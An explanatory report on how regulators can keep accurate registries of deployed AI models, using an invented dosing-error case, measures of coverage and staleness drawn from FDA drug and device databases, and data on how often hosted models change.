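# Keeping Accurate Registries of Deployed AI Models

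## What a registry of AI models is and what regulators use it for

A registry of AI models is an official list of the models in use in a country or market, or of the products and activities that depend on them. A regulator, or another body acting on its behalf, keeps the list. A typical entry gives the model's name, the company that made it, whether it is still on the market and whom to contact. Governments already keep similar lists for medical devices, medicines, chemicals, nuclear material and food plants. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) calls registries a basic tool of government, because officials who know what is for sale and who makes it can hold somebody responsible when a product does harm.

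### One flawed version and the people who run it

In this invented case, a company named Calder sells a language model, Calder 4. Customers use it over the internet, and two cloud companies run copies for their own customers. In March Calder moves from version 4.1 to version 4.2. In May a hospital pharmacist finds that the software that summarises referral letters has changed a dose of 2,5 mg to 25 mg. Version 4.2 sometimes drops the decimal comma when it copies figures from a scanned table, which version 4.1 never did. The pharmacist phones the national regulator.

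The official who takes the call knows only the name on the hospital's screen, LetterBrief, and needs to find out which AI models it uses. LetterBrief is an AI system, a product that a small software firm has built around one or more models, with its own instructions, settings and interface. A model is the trained set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that produces outputs from inputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives much the same definitions. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reached a close variant in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* after searching 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents.

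An official who learns of a fault needs to know whether it lies in the model or the system, because that determines who must be warned. A fault in LetterBrief's settings affects only LetterBrief, while a fault in the weights is present in every system that runs them. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case that depended on this distinction. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model, because parts of the app itself had drawn out the behaviour.

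Calder's fault is in only one version of its weights. A version is a model or system in one fixed state that people can tell apart from earlier and later states. LetterBrief's code requests "calder-4", and Calder decides which version that name refers to. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives a real example from OpenAI, where the name gpt-4o can be switched to newer models but gpt-4o-2024-11-20 always refers to the same one. The model behind a changeable name can start to behave very differently. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. So the official needs to know which fixed version "calder-4" referred to on the day of the error, and LetterBrief's maker may never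 have recorded it.

Then she has to find everyone else who runs 4.2. Calder and the firm behind LetterBrief are providers, organisations that develop a model or system and make it available. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model or system in its own work. A deployment is one organisation's use of one version for one purpose, so a hospital that runs 4.2 on both referral letters and staff rotas has two deployments. Calder's internal use of 4.2 also counts. The definition of a deployer in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise covers both internal use and products for the public.

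Suppose Calder has 120 direct customers. A hundred of them use the model in their own work, and the other 20 are software firms that each sell a product built on it to 30 clients. If each of the 100 customers and 600 clients uses the model for one purpose, there are 700 deployments, not counting those of the cloud companies' customers. Calder's customer list shows 100 of the 700, and the rest are spread across the 20 software firms' own lists.

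In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map which organisations supply which others, and counted 852 organisations within two steps downstream of OpenAI. ByteDance, for example, got OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The count is only a rough guide because it includes some organisations that receive something other than a model and misses supply arrangements that appear only in private contracts.

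The flaw is more urgent for some of the 700 than for others. A pharmacy or payroll office has to deal with it before Monday, while an estate agent who drafts adverts with 4.2 can wait. The official therefore needs to know the purpose of each deployment, in enough detail to tell a hospital's use of the model for dosing from its use for staff rotas. She also needs a contact with the authority to switch the system off, and a phone number that someone answers at weekends. McKernon and colleagues include emergency contact details among the basic fields of an entry. Finally, she needs a dated statement from each deployer that it has stopped using 4.2, so that she can tell when the danger has passed.

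If a model runs only on its provider's servers, one call to the provider would stop most new errors, and Calder can withdraw 4.2 from its servers within the hour. But cloud companies that also offer a model may withdraw it later. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Haiku model from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. That was an ordinary retirement, and a safety recall would presumably go faster. If Calder had published the weights for download, nobody could recall them, because such models spread through channels that range from mainstream hosting sites to dark-web forums (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Withdrawal also doesn't correct the two months of wrong doses already recorded in patients' files. To find them, the regulator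 has to know who ran 4.2 between March and May.

### What each use asks of an entry

The pharmacist's call illustrates two uses of a registry, tracing an incident and running a recall. Regulators also want registries for planning inspections, linking safety evaluations to the versions tested, and counting existing models. Each use relies on different registry fields.

| Use | Fields it needs |
|---|---|
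| Tracing an incident | Fixed version identifier; names of the products that contain it; dates on which each deployment ran each version |
| Recall | Every deployment of the version, including copies on cloud services; purpose; emergency contact; date of withdrawal |
| Planning inspections | Deployer, location and purpose; number of people affected; date of the last change |
| Tying an evaluation to a version | Identifier of the version under test; date and results; identifier of the version now in service |
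| Counting | One unique identifier per model; provider; current status |

Tracing depends on past records, so a registry that overwrites old values can't support it. By the time the pharmacist phones, LetterBrief may already be on 4.3, and an entry that shows only the current version would point the official to the wrong model. The identifier also has to be hard to fake. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that a system's name in a message proves little, because an attacker can copy it.

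McKernon and colleagues describe how, under the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, laboratories must disclose which agents they handle, who has access to them and what safety measures are in place. Inspectors then check these disclosures on site. An AI regulator with a few dozen inspectors and thousands of deployments to oversee would similarly use each deployment's registered purpose and scale to decide which to inspect first.

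Regulators can use a registry to tie safety evaluations to specific model versions, and current public information falls shortest here. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic identifies the exact version it tested by a name that customers can call. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the version now in use is the one in the safety report. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not link either to gpt-5-2025-08-07, a version customers can call. The study covers only public documents, and the companies may well have internal records that link tested versions to deployed ones. If so, requiring them to file that information would add little work.

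The gap matters because officials rely on old test results. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of AI hiring tools, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) checked how well bias results still apply after a year. He had four language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. When he returned to the models a year later, the providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route he had used. The fourth was still available under its old name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. The study covered only four models and tested investment decisions rather than hiring, but a registry entry listing both the tested and current versions would at least have shown which results had lapsed.

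Regulators can use a registry to count AI models. In 2023 Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly wrote in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose about generative models, and they argued for registration mainly to learn who was building what. Public sources can supply some of this information, but the evidence is thin. About 80 per cent of the links that Cen and colleagues found, counted month by month, appear in only one document. Any count depends on what one entry stands for. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and McKernon and colleagues put the number of models under that name by 2024 at fifty or more.

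These uses require different lists. One row per model, updated yearly, might be enough for counting, but a recall needs one row per deployment, correct to within days. A regulator that relies on the first kind of list for recalls will discover that it is inadequate only when someone reports a problem.

### Things with similar names

Software engineers also use "model registry" to mean an internal tool in which a team stores its own models and tracks their versions. *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model based Systems* (2023) describes one form, a "co-versioning registry" that records which versions of several AI components belong together. Such a tool can be very accurate about what a company has built, but it has no legal standing and covers nothing outside the company. It is most useful to a regulator when the provider uses it to fill in official entries.

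A model card is a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. As products have grown, some developers have changed the name to "system card". OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has used the new name since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. The official in the Calder case could use a card to check how version 4.2 did on arithmetic, but not to find the hospitals.

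Incident databases hold reports of things that have gone wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists medical devices and their makers in one set of records and collects reports of device failures and injuries in a separate database called MAUDE. The pharmacist's report would belong in an incident database, and it becomes much more useful once an official can match it to a registry entry and see who else has the same product.

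### Devices, trials and chemicals

Most of what anyone knows about keeping registries accurate comes from older lists that governments built for other purposes.

Device registries exist so that a regulator can find the maker of a faulty product and get the product out of use. In the United States, companies register their establishments and list their devices with the FDA, and a separate database records a unique identifier, product name, model and version for each type of device. These registries are the closest match to AI registries, because a faulty infusion pump has a maker, a version number and hospitals that depend on it, and may have reached them through a distributor who holds the only record of the sale. However, the FDA's database doesn't record which ward has which pump, so it corresponds to a registry of models and versions without their deployments. A pump also stays the same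 until somebody services it, whereas Calder can change what LetterBrief runs on overnight.

Clinical trial registries list studies of treatments in people. Sponsors, the companies or universities that run the trials, register a study around the time it starts so that patients and doctors can find it, and so that people know it took place even if an unwelcome result is never published. A trial resembles an AI deployment in that its status changes, from recruiting to completed or abandoned, and its entry stays accurate only if the sponsor keeps updating it. But a trial has a planned end and one sponsor who knows everything about it, while LetterBrief's use in the hospital has neither.

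Governments use chemical registries to track which substances are in circulation, in what amounts and with what hazards. Under the EU's REACH regulation, companies that make or import more than one tonne of a substance a year must register its identity, uses and safety data. One substance can pass through many firms into thousands of products, much as one model can. Otherwise, chemical registries are the least similar of the three to a registry of AI models, because a substance has no versions. Benzene is always the same molecule, so its safety data do not become outdated when a supplier updates its product.

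None of these things changes as fast as a hosted model, which runs on a provider's or a cloud company's servers. *AI Assurance* (2026) puts the usual life of a hosted version at 12 to 18 months from general release. Facchini found that providers give between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements. Within that life, the model behind a name may change many times. Abraham and Bucknall traced ten documented releases in 19 months, or roughly one every two months, under the name deepseek-chat, used by the Chinese company DeepSeek. If a registry entry gave the exact version behind that name and the provider updated the entry once a year, it would typically become wrong within two months and stay wrong for the other ten.

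## How to measure whether a registry is accurate

An entry is stale if it was correct when filed but no longer matches the facts, as happens with a yearly entry for deepseek-chat. Registries also omit some models that are in use and keep some entries for models that are no longer in use. A regulator has to measure each of these three failures separately, because a registry can have very few of one and many of another.

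### Missing, dead and stale entries

In the earlier example, Calder 4 has 700 deployments. Suppose the national registry holds 840 entries for the model. Of these, 630 are live entries, which describe real deployments. The other 210 are dead entries, for deployments that have ended or never existed. The remaining 70 of the 700 real deployments have no entry. Among the 630 live entries, 126 have at least one wrong field, such as an old version number or the phone number of someone who has left.

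| Measure | Formula | Calder 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | live entries ÷ all real deployments | 630 ÷ 700 = 90% |
| Dead share | dead entries ÷ all entries | 210 ÷ 840 = 25% |
| Stale share | live entries with a wrong field ÷ live entries | 126 ÷ 630 = 20% |

Here, the share of stale entries also includes those that were wrong from the start, because a checker who finds a wrong version number can rarely tell when it became wrong.

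An official who recalls version 4.2 has a live and correct entry for only 504 of the 700 deployments, or 72 per cent, and she makes 210 useless phone calls because of dead entries. She can learn little about the registry's accuracy from the total number of entries. If only 70 entries had been dead, the registry would have held 700 entries, matching the number of deployments, even though a tenth of the deployments were missing.

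Rules that reduce one kind of error can increase another. If a regulator never deletes entries, the registry keeps its coverage but accumulates entries for models that are no longer deployed. Deleting every entry whose filer misses a deadline clears those out, but also removes some models that are still deployed.

### The Drug Code Directory in 2005

The FDA's National Drug Code Directory lists the medicines on sale in the United States. Each package size of each product has its own code, and firms must tell the FDA when they start or stop selling a product. *The Food and Drug Administration's National Drug Code Directory* (2006), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, compared the Directory with First DataBank, a commercial database of drug prices, using February 2005 data from both. Firms report to First DataBank voluntarily, but its staff follow up with them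 for updates.

The Directory held 123,856 codes for prescription drugs and First DataBank held 47,814. The inspectors matched the two lists, then drew random samples from the codes that appeared in only one and asked the firms whether each product was still on sale. They separately sampled the codes in the FDA's pending file, which holds incomplete submissions.

| Where the code appeared | Codes | Usable sample | What firms' answers and FDA files showed | Estimate for the group (95% range) |
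|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory only | 94,682 | 199 | 72 no longer sold, or listed in error | 34,257 dead (27,887 to 40,626) |
| First DataBank only | 13,163 | 96 | 67 on sale | 9,187 missing (7,960 to 10,413) |
| First DataBank and the pending file | 5,479 | 100 | 94 on sale | 5,150 stuck (4,893 to 5,407) |

These figures can be combined because they all count package codes in the same month, although the inspectors write of "drug products". Dead entries made up 34,257 of the Directory's 123,856 entries, or 28 per cent. The 36 per cent in the findings is the share of dead entries in the Directory-only group, and the FDA complained that it did not describe the whole Directory. Removing the dead entries leaves 89,599 live ones, so coverage was 89,599 ÷ (89,599 + 9,187), or 91 per cent. Coverage falls to 86 per cent if pending products are also counted as missing, since an official who searched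 the Directory would not have found them either.

Both results probably make the Directory look more accurate than it was. The inspectors did not sample the 29,174 codes that appeared in both lists, so the 28 per cent is correct only if all of those were live. They could also find a missing product only if First DataBank listed it. They did not check fields such as strength or manufacturer, so the study does not measure the stale share.

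The same office estimated in 1991 that the Directory was missing about 8,000 products and wrongly listed 1,400, out of roughly 39,000. If those figures count the same things, coverage was about 82 per cent and about 4 per cent of entries were dead. Over the next 15 years coverage improved, but the share of dead entries grew more than sevenfold.

Firms had good reason to list a new drug, because border agents and billing systems use the codes, but little reason to report that they had dropped one. The causes of the dead entries fit this explanation. In 54 per cent of cases, the firm had withdrawn the product without telling the FDA. In another 18 per cent, it had given the product a new code and left the old one on the list, much as Calder might register version 4.2 and forget to remove 4.1. In 12.5 per cent, the firm had closed, and in another 12.5 per cent, it didn't know it had ever listed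 the product. The FDA's own mistakes caused under 3 per cent.

For the missing entries, the inspectors often couldn't establish who was at fault. Firms admitted that they had not filed for 16 per cent of them. They said they had filed for another 28 per cent but had no proof, and for 46 per cent their proof was doubtful (some firms sent the form only after the inspectors asked about it). For the remaining 9 per cent, the completed forms were in the FDA's files. More than three-quarters of the missing products had been in First DataBank for over a year, so slow paperwork doesn't explain the gap. One firm had kept 1,932 products there for at least eight years without ever listing any with the FDA. As of August 2005 the agency had not acted against any firm solely for failing to list or update its products.

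Pending submissions had waited 26 months on average. The FDA stopped telling firms what was wrong with their forms from 2001 to 2005, and only 41 per cent of the firms surveyed routinely checked that their products were listed. About a third of the pending products were held up because a company that repackages a drug can't list it until the manufacturer has. An AI registry that accepted LetterBrief only after Calder had filed would cause the same delay.

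### Checking a sample by hand

The simplest test of a registry is to draw entries at random, check each one against the facts and count the errors. The number of entries to draw is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the error rate that the regulator expects and d is the margin of error she will accept. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 per cent: about 95 of every 100 such samples would give a result within d of the truth. For an expected error rate of 20 per cent and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or 246. A regulator with no idea of the error rate can use 50 per cent, which gives the largest sample, 385. The inspectors' own figures fit the formula: 199 codes with an error rate of 36 per cent give a margin of 6.7 points, which is the range they published.

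The size of the registry hardly matters once it is large, so a sample of 246 entries is enough for a registry of ten thousand or ten million. For a small registry, the regulator can divide the sample size n by 1 + (n − 1)/N, where N is the number of entries in the registry. For the 840 Calder entries, that cuts the sample to about 190. Rare errors require a much larger sample, with about 3,000 entries needed to measure a 2 per cent error rate to within half a point. Separate figures for hospitals and payroll offices require a full sample of each.

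Dropping filers who don't reply can make a registry look more accurate than it is. The inspectors got no reply to ten of their 200 requests about possibly dead codes because the firms had closed. They confirmed the closures through internet searches and FDA records, and counted the products as dead. Without those ten, the error rate in that group would have been 33 per cent instead of 36.

However large it is, a sample of the registry contains only things that are on the registry, so it can't measure coverage.

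### Comparing the registry with a second list

To measure coverage, a regulator needs a second list compiled for a different purpose, such as import records or a trade database. She looks up each item from that list in the registry and counts how many appear. She also has to investigate the mismatches. About 76 per cent of the Directory's codes were absent from First DataBank, and if the inspectors had counted all of those as dead, they would have overstated the dead share almost threefold.

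Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method, capture-recapture, works for registries too. If the registry has n1 live entries, the second list has n2 and m appear on both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m

Suppose a registry lists 400 deployments, a second source lists 150, and 90 are on both. The registry therefore includes 60 per cent of the deployments in the second source. If it includes the same share of all deployments, its 400 entries are 60 per cent of a total of about 667. With 150 deployments in the second source, the 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

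First DataBank held about 43,500 live codes, of which 29,174 were also in the Directory. That puts the Directory's coverage at 67 per cent, compared with 86 per cent from the simpler calculation. The 86 per cent is right only if First DataBank held every product the Directory lacked, but First DataBank held only about a third of the live codes in the Directory, so it very probably lacked many of those the Directory lacked too. The two-list method estimates that about 44,000 codes were missing from the Directory, three times as many as the inspectors found.

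Capture-recapture depends on the two lists being independent, and in practice they rarely are. Large firms have compliance staff and also appear in trade databases, while a small firm may be on neither list. The 400, 150 and 90 could have come from this population:

| | Real deployments | On the registry | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 300 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
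| Small firms | 600 | 200 | 30 | 10 |
| All | 900 | 400 | 150 | 90 |

True coverage is 400 out of 900, or 44 per cent, but the formula gives 60 per cent because the second list consists mostly of large firms, which the registry covers well. The regulator can remove this bias by estimating each group separately: 200 × 120 ÷ 80 gives 300 large-firm deployments, and 200 × 30 ÷ 10 gives 600 small-firm ones. She can't correct for a difference she doesn't know about, or for deployments that neither list could ever include.

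Other errors push the estimate the opposite way. If 10 of the 90 shared deployments have different names on the two lists and nobody matches them, m falls to 80 and coverage appears to be 53 per cent. The firm with 1,932 unlisted products similarly lowered the Directory's apparent coverage, because it supplied up to one in seven of the codes found only in First DataBank. Those omissions were one firm's failure and are weak evidence of how well the Directory covers other firms.

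### How quickly entries go stale

Checking entries shows how many are stale today. A regulator who is still designing a registry wants to predict that share, and can use a method developed for search engines. A search engine keeps copies of web pages, which change without notice, and refreshes them periodically. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina calculated what share of the copies is up to date on average. In a registry, the equivalent of a refresh is a confirmation, a filer's periodic statement that an entry is still correct.

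Suppose that entries change at random moments, λ times a year on average. The chance that an entry has not changed within a time t after its last refresh is e^(−λt). If filers refresh every T years, the average of that chance over the whole interval is (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λT, so

average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λT

If a registry refreshes its entries once a year, an entry whose facts change once every ten years is out of date about 5 per cent of the time, and one whose facts change four times a year is out of date about 75 per cent of the time. Monthly refreshes reduce the figure for the faster-changing entry to 15 per cent. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that keeping 80 per cent of entries correct requires refreshing them about twice as often as they change, which is roughly every six weeks for entries that change four times a year.

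Some registries instead require filers to report each change. If every report arrives after a delay D, an entry is accurate only if nothing changed during the last D, so the share of stale entries is 1 − e^(−λD), where λ is the rate of change. At four changes a year, a 15-day delay leaves 15 per cent of entries stale, the same as monthly refreshes. Real delays vary widely between filers, as clinical trial registries show.

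Both formulas treat changes as random. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested this by visiting about 720,000 web pages a day for four months in 1999, and the gaps between changes fitted the prediction well. They warned that daily visits couldn't show the pattern for the pages that changed fastest, and that pages on a regular schedule might not fit. AI releases tend to come in bunches. Anthropic launched three models between 22 September and 7 October 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* and *Release notes*. Several changes in quick succession make an entry stale only once, so on average the formula overstates how often entries are out of date. Even so, deployers who confirmed their entries every 1 September, just before these launches, and moved straight to each new model would have had wrong entries within six weeks and for the rest of the year.

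Skipped confirmations do more damage. If each filer randomly skips half of the monthly confirmations, the 15 per cent rises to 34 per cent. A filer who ticks "still correct" without checking has also skipped the confirmation, but the registry shows it as done.

Rates of change also differ between entries. If half of them change eight times a year and half never do, the average is still four, but yearly refreshes leave about 44 per cent stale, compared with 75 per cent if every entry changed four times a year. Cho and Garcia-Molina took five items that changed between one and five times a day, with five refreshes a day to share among them. The schedule that kept the most items fresh never refreshed the fastest-changing one. A regulator with a limited number of checks who is judged only on her stale share would likewise do best by ignoring the models that change most often. Cho and Garcia-Molina's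 other measure, the average time since an out-of-date item changed, avoids this problem because it worsens every day such an item is neglected.

### How often AI models change

The right value of λ depends on what the entry describes. A model version changes least often when the deployer stays on one dated version for as long as the provider offers it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and retired it in August 2026, and other recent versions lasted up to 14 months. Even this deployer therefore has to change the version on its entry about once a year.

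A model can also change while its name stays the same. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words of its reply. They flagged a change only when the probabilities shifted far beyond their usual variation, and found 37 changes, or 0.86 per endpoint a year. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks, which mostly hosts other developers' open models. The test can't distinguish new weights from new server software, so a regulator might not count all 37 as new versions. Two hosting companies refused to discuss the suspected changes, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

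A second study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), found a higher rate of change with a different test. The researchers looked for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a tiny change to the model shifts that split. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed, or about 2.4 changes a year each. With only eight events, the true rate could be anywhere from about one to nearly five a year, and the researchers had picked cheap endpoints, so the figure is weak evidence about the leading models. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the changes, in which the hosting company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

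Deployers who always move to the newest version see faster change. Anthropic's retirement dates imply five new versions of Opus, three of Sonnet, three of Fable and one of Haiku in 2026, up to early December, so four changes a year is a fair working figure for a deployment that follows one product line. Abraham and Bucknall traced about six deepseek-chat releases a year. The pace may also be rising. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter, counted 24 flagship releases from seven developers in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026.

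Consumer products change fastest. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six changes to ChatGPT's Instant model between October 2025 and May 2026, or about nine a year, and omit some launches. One of the six changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model, so it counts only if the registry entry describes an AI system rather than a model.

| Type of entry | Changes a year | Stale share, yearly refresh | Stale share, monthly refresh | Stale share, each change reported after 7 days |
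|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details that rarely change | 0.1 | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Deployment that stays on one dated version | 1 | 37% | 4% | 2% |
| Deployment that follows a product line | 4 | 75% | 15% | 7% |
| Consumer chat product | 9 | 89% | 30% | 16% |

These rates count only version changes, and changes to other fields add to them. If the contact changes every two years and the purpose changes every year, the entry for a deployment that follows a product line has 5.5 changes a year instead of 4.

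Filers can report only the changes they know about. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at some settings, and by mistake did the same at the setting meant for the hardest questions. It restored the longer time at that setting 25 days later. Chauvin and colleagues describe a similar case from 2025, in which faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found the cause. At the peak the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

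## What counts as one model: identifiers and versions

A regulator needs a rule for deciding when two entries refer to the same thing, whatever she chooses to list. Suppose a hospital registers "Calder 4", a cloud company registers "Calder 4.2, 8-bit" and LetterBrief's maker registers "calder-4". All three may run identical weights, or each may run something different. An official who wants to recall 4.2 can't tell whether the hospital or LetterBrief's maker uses it. She also can't count the models, because the three names could stand for one, two or three.

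Hospitals had the same trouble with catheters and pumps because manufacturers, distributors and hospitals each numbered them in their own way. In 2013 the United States introduced a shared identifier.

### How the device identifier works

The FDA's *Unique Device Identification System* (2013) requires a unique device identifier (UDI) on the label and package of each medical device, with some exceptions. The UDI must appear both in plain text and in a form a scanner can read.

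A UDI has two parts. The device identifier is fixed and identifies the version or model and its labeler, the company whose label is on the device. The production identifier varies and gives details such as the lot, serial number or expiry date. Two infusion pumps of the same model share a device identifier but have different serial numbers.

Labelers get their numbers from private issuing agencies that the FDA accredits. The FDA's guidance document *Global Unique Device Identification Database (GUDID)* (2024) names three: GS1, HIBCC and ICCBBA. The regulation, *Unique Device Identification* in the eCFR, requires each agency to send the FDA a yearly list of the labelers that use its numbers. The FDA can compare that list with its own database to find companies that haven't filed.

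A labeler must assign a new device identifier whenever a change results in a new version or model. The regulation defines a version or model as all devices whose specifications, performance, size and composition fall within limits set by the labeler. Each type of package also needs its own identifier, so a device sold singly, in boxes of 30 and in cartons of 12 boxes has three. A company that relabels somebody else's device must give it a new identifier and keep a record of the old one. Nobody may reuse a discontinued device's identifier for a different device.

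The labeler then files an entry for each version in a public database, GUDID, within 15 days of the first sale. For seven days after publication, the labeler can correct almost anything. The system then locks the fields that define the device, except in rare cases, so a labeler can't turn one device's entry into another's by editing it. *Coming Soon*, from the US National Library of Medicine, which runs the public copy, describes a further safeguard from 2018. Each entry keeps a permanent key even if its device identifier changes, and each revision has a number and a date.

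GUDID holds no production identifiers, such as lot and serial numbers. That is reasonable for a pump, whose serial number belongs in the hospital's records. The omission matters more for software, because the FDA lets makers of stand-alone software put the version number in the lot field. If Calder 4 were a medical device and Calder used that option, versions 4.1 and 4.2 could share one GUDID entry, and the official would have to ask each hospital which version it ran.

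European regulators have a more exact rule for software. According to the MDCG (2018), a group of device regulators from EU countries, software needs a new device identifier after any change that affects its original performance, its safety or the interpretation of its data. A new name, version number, critical warning or interface language also requires one. *MDCG 2018-5*, a guide by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, lists new algorithms and database structures as examples of changes that require a new device identifier, and says minor revisions change only the production identifier.

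This rule assumes the maker knows what a change does. A programmer who fixes a bug can usually say which functions the fix affects, but retraining can change billions of weights at once. Calder released 4.2 without knowing that it dropped decimal commas. If Calder had thought the update was minor and called it 4.1.1, it could have kept the old device identifier in good faith.

### How accurate the American database is

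Labelers use the freedom that the definition gives them. AHRMM, the association of US hospital supply managers, brought together about 60 people from manufacturers, hospitals, the FDA and issuing agencies to produce its *Unique Device Identifier (UDI-DI) Communication Change Process Report* (2021). One manufacturer told the group that it uses a 64-item checklist to decide whether a change needs a new identifier. Some manufacturers give several identifiers to what a hospital regards as one device. A company that buys part of another firm has to renumber the products it bought if it doesn't also acquire the rights to the firm's prefix.

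Hospitals said that most manufacturers had no formal process for telling them when or why an identifier changed. None of the major purchasing systems could hold more than one identifier for the same device without customisation, and none could track changes. GUDID has a field for a device's previous identifier. The FDA at first limited this field to mergers and acquisitions, then widened it in 2019 to cover other renumbering of an unchanged device.

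A second report, AHRMM's *Global UDI Database (GUDID) Best Practices Guide* (2023), lists six important fields that are often missing or inaccurate: catalogue number, version or model, description, type of device, size and customer contact. The FDA already knew of complaints, and its *Optimizing GUDID Data Quality* sets out its 2018 plans to write clearer instructions for ten fields and to work with labelers on their data.

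In *GUDID Data-Quality Checklist*, Chen (2026) counted the blank fields in the whole public database as of 10 June 2026. Of 5,083,948 entries, 1,032,945 (20.3 per cent) had no description, but only about 27 had no version or model number. Another field, the product code, which is the FDA's label for a type of device, was blank in 0.6 per cent of entries. Chen is a consultant, and no official figure confirms the count, but the pattern fits the FDA's rules, which require a version or model number and leave the description optional. AHRMM has asked the FDA to make descriptions compulsory.

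A filled field can still lack the intended information. AHRMM advises manufacturers to enter the catalogue number if a device has no version number, and 9999999999 if they have no customer phone line. A count of blank fields would treat both fields as complete. Chen's figures also can't show how many devices are missing from GUDID or how many of its entries are dead.

Even a field that is filled in for every entry may not answer a regulator's question. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* (Ceross and Bergmann, 2021) examined how many of the 2,628,409 devices that labelers had entered by August 2020 were software. A search by an international list of device types found 6,193 with "software" in the name, but these included machines that merely contain software. A search by the FDA's product codes found 515, but missed any software whose labeler had chosen another code. An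 AI regulator who wants a list of products that contain a language model should therefore ask filers directly whether their product contains one.

### Europe's database in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) provided for a similar database, EUDAMED. The European Commission opened its device module for voluntary use in October 2021. Four of the six modules became compulsory on 28 May 2026, according to *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026), a notice from the Irish regulator, HPRA. Manufacturers must now register a new device before they sell the first unit, and had until 28 November 2026 to register most older ones. In mid-2026 the Commission had still not declared the other two modules, for incident reports and clinical studies, ready for use, according to Obelis' *Is EUDAMED Fully Functional?*

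MedDeviceGuide's *EUDAMED at Scale* counted 1,292,737 device identifiers in March 2026, when filing was still voluntary. That figure therefore can't measure coverage under the compulsory rules, and the November deadline is too recent for a fair test of it.

EUDAMED adds a level above the device identifier. *Software as Medical Device in Europe*, by the law firm MoFo, describes a "Basic" identifier that links devices with the same intended purpose, risk class and essential design. In the example, Calder 4 would be the family, 4.2 the version and a particular build of 4.2 the production detail.

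Two problems in EUDAMED are likely to recur with AI. First, distributors that sold a device under their own trade name had been getting their own identifiers for it, so one device had some identifiers linked to its manufacturer and others to a distributor. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2026-5* reports that regulators now allow only the manufacturer to register the device. Cloud companies that offer Calder 4.2 under their own product names would create the same duplicates. The second problem is the large number of nearly identical products, such as contact lenses that differ only in strength. For lenses and spectacles, RAPS's *MDCG outlines timeline for complying with new UDI* describes a "Master" identifier that covers many similar items in one entry.

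### Six possible units for an AI registry

A regulator could give an entry to any of six things, and the choice greatly affects the size of the registry. Suppose Calder replaces its model four times in a year, so customers use five versions, and each version runs at three levels of compression. Its 100 direct customers and 20 software firms each write their own system prompt (system instructions) and revise it every month. Each of the 700 deployments starts 50 agents a day on 250 working days. An agent is software that uses a model to carry out a task by itself, for example by reading files and sending messages.

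| Unit | Entries in a year | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | 15 | Any change to the weights | Changes to instructions, settings and server software |
| Provider's version name, such as calder-4.2 | 5 | Releases the provider announces | Changes made without a new name |
| Changeable API name, such as calder-4 | 1 | Use of the product line | Every change of version |
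| Full configuration | 2,040 | Changes to weights, compression, instructions and sampling settings | Who uses it and for what |
| Product | 20 | Seller and purpose | The model inside |
| Running agent | 8,750,000 | Which agent took a given action | The model, unless someone records it |

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Copies of the same file always have the same hash, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different one. Anyone who has a model's weights can therefore check that they match the registry without relying on the file's name. But comparing hashes doesn't reveal whether two different files contain nearly the same model or unrelated ones, so someone can hide a copy by changing one weight slightly. For a hosted model, only the provider and the cloud companies have the file, so outsiders can't check its hash.

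A version name is easy to record, and hospitals can read it, but it is reliable only if the provider never changes what it refers to. Recording the API name, which software uses to request a model, creates a single entry that rarely looks out of date because it omits the version behind that name, which can change.

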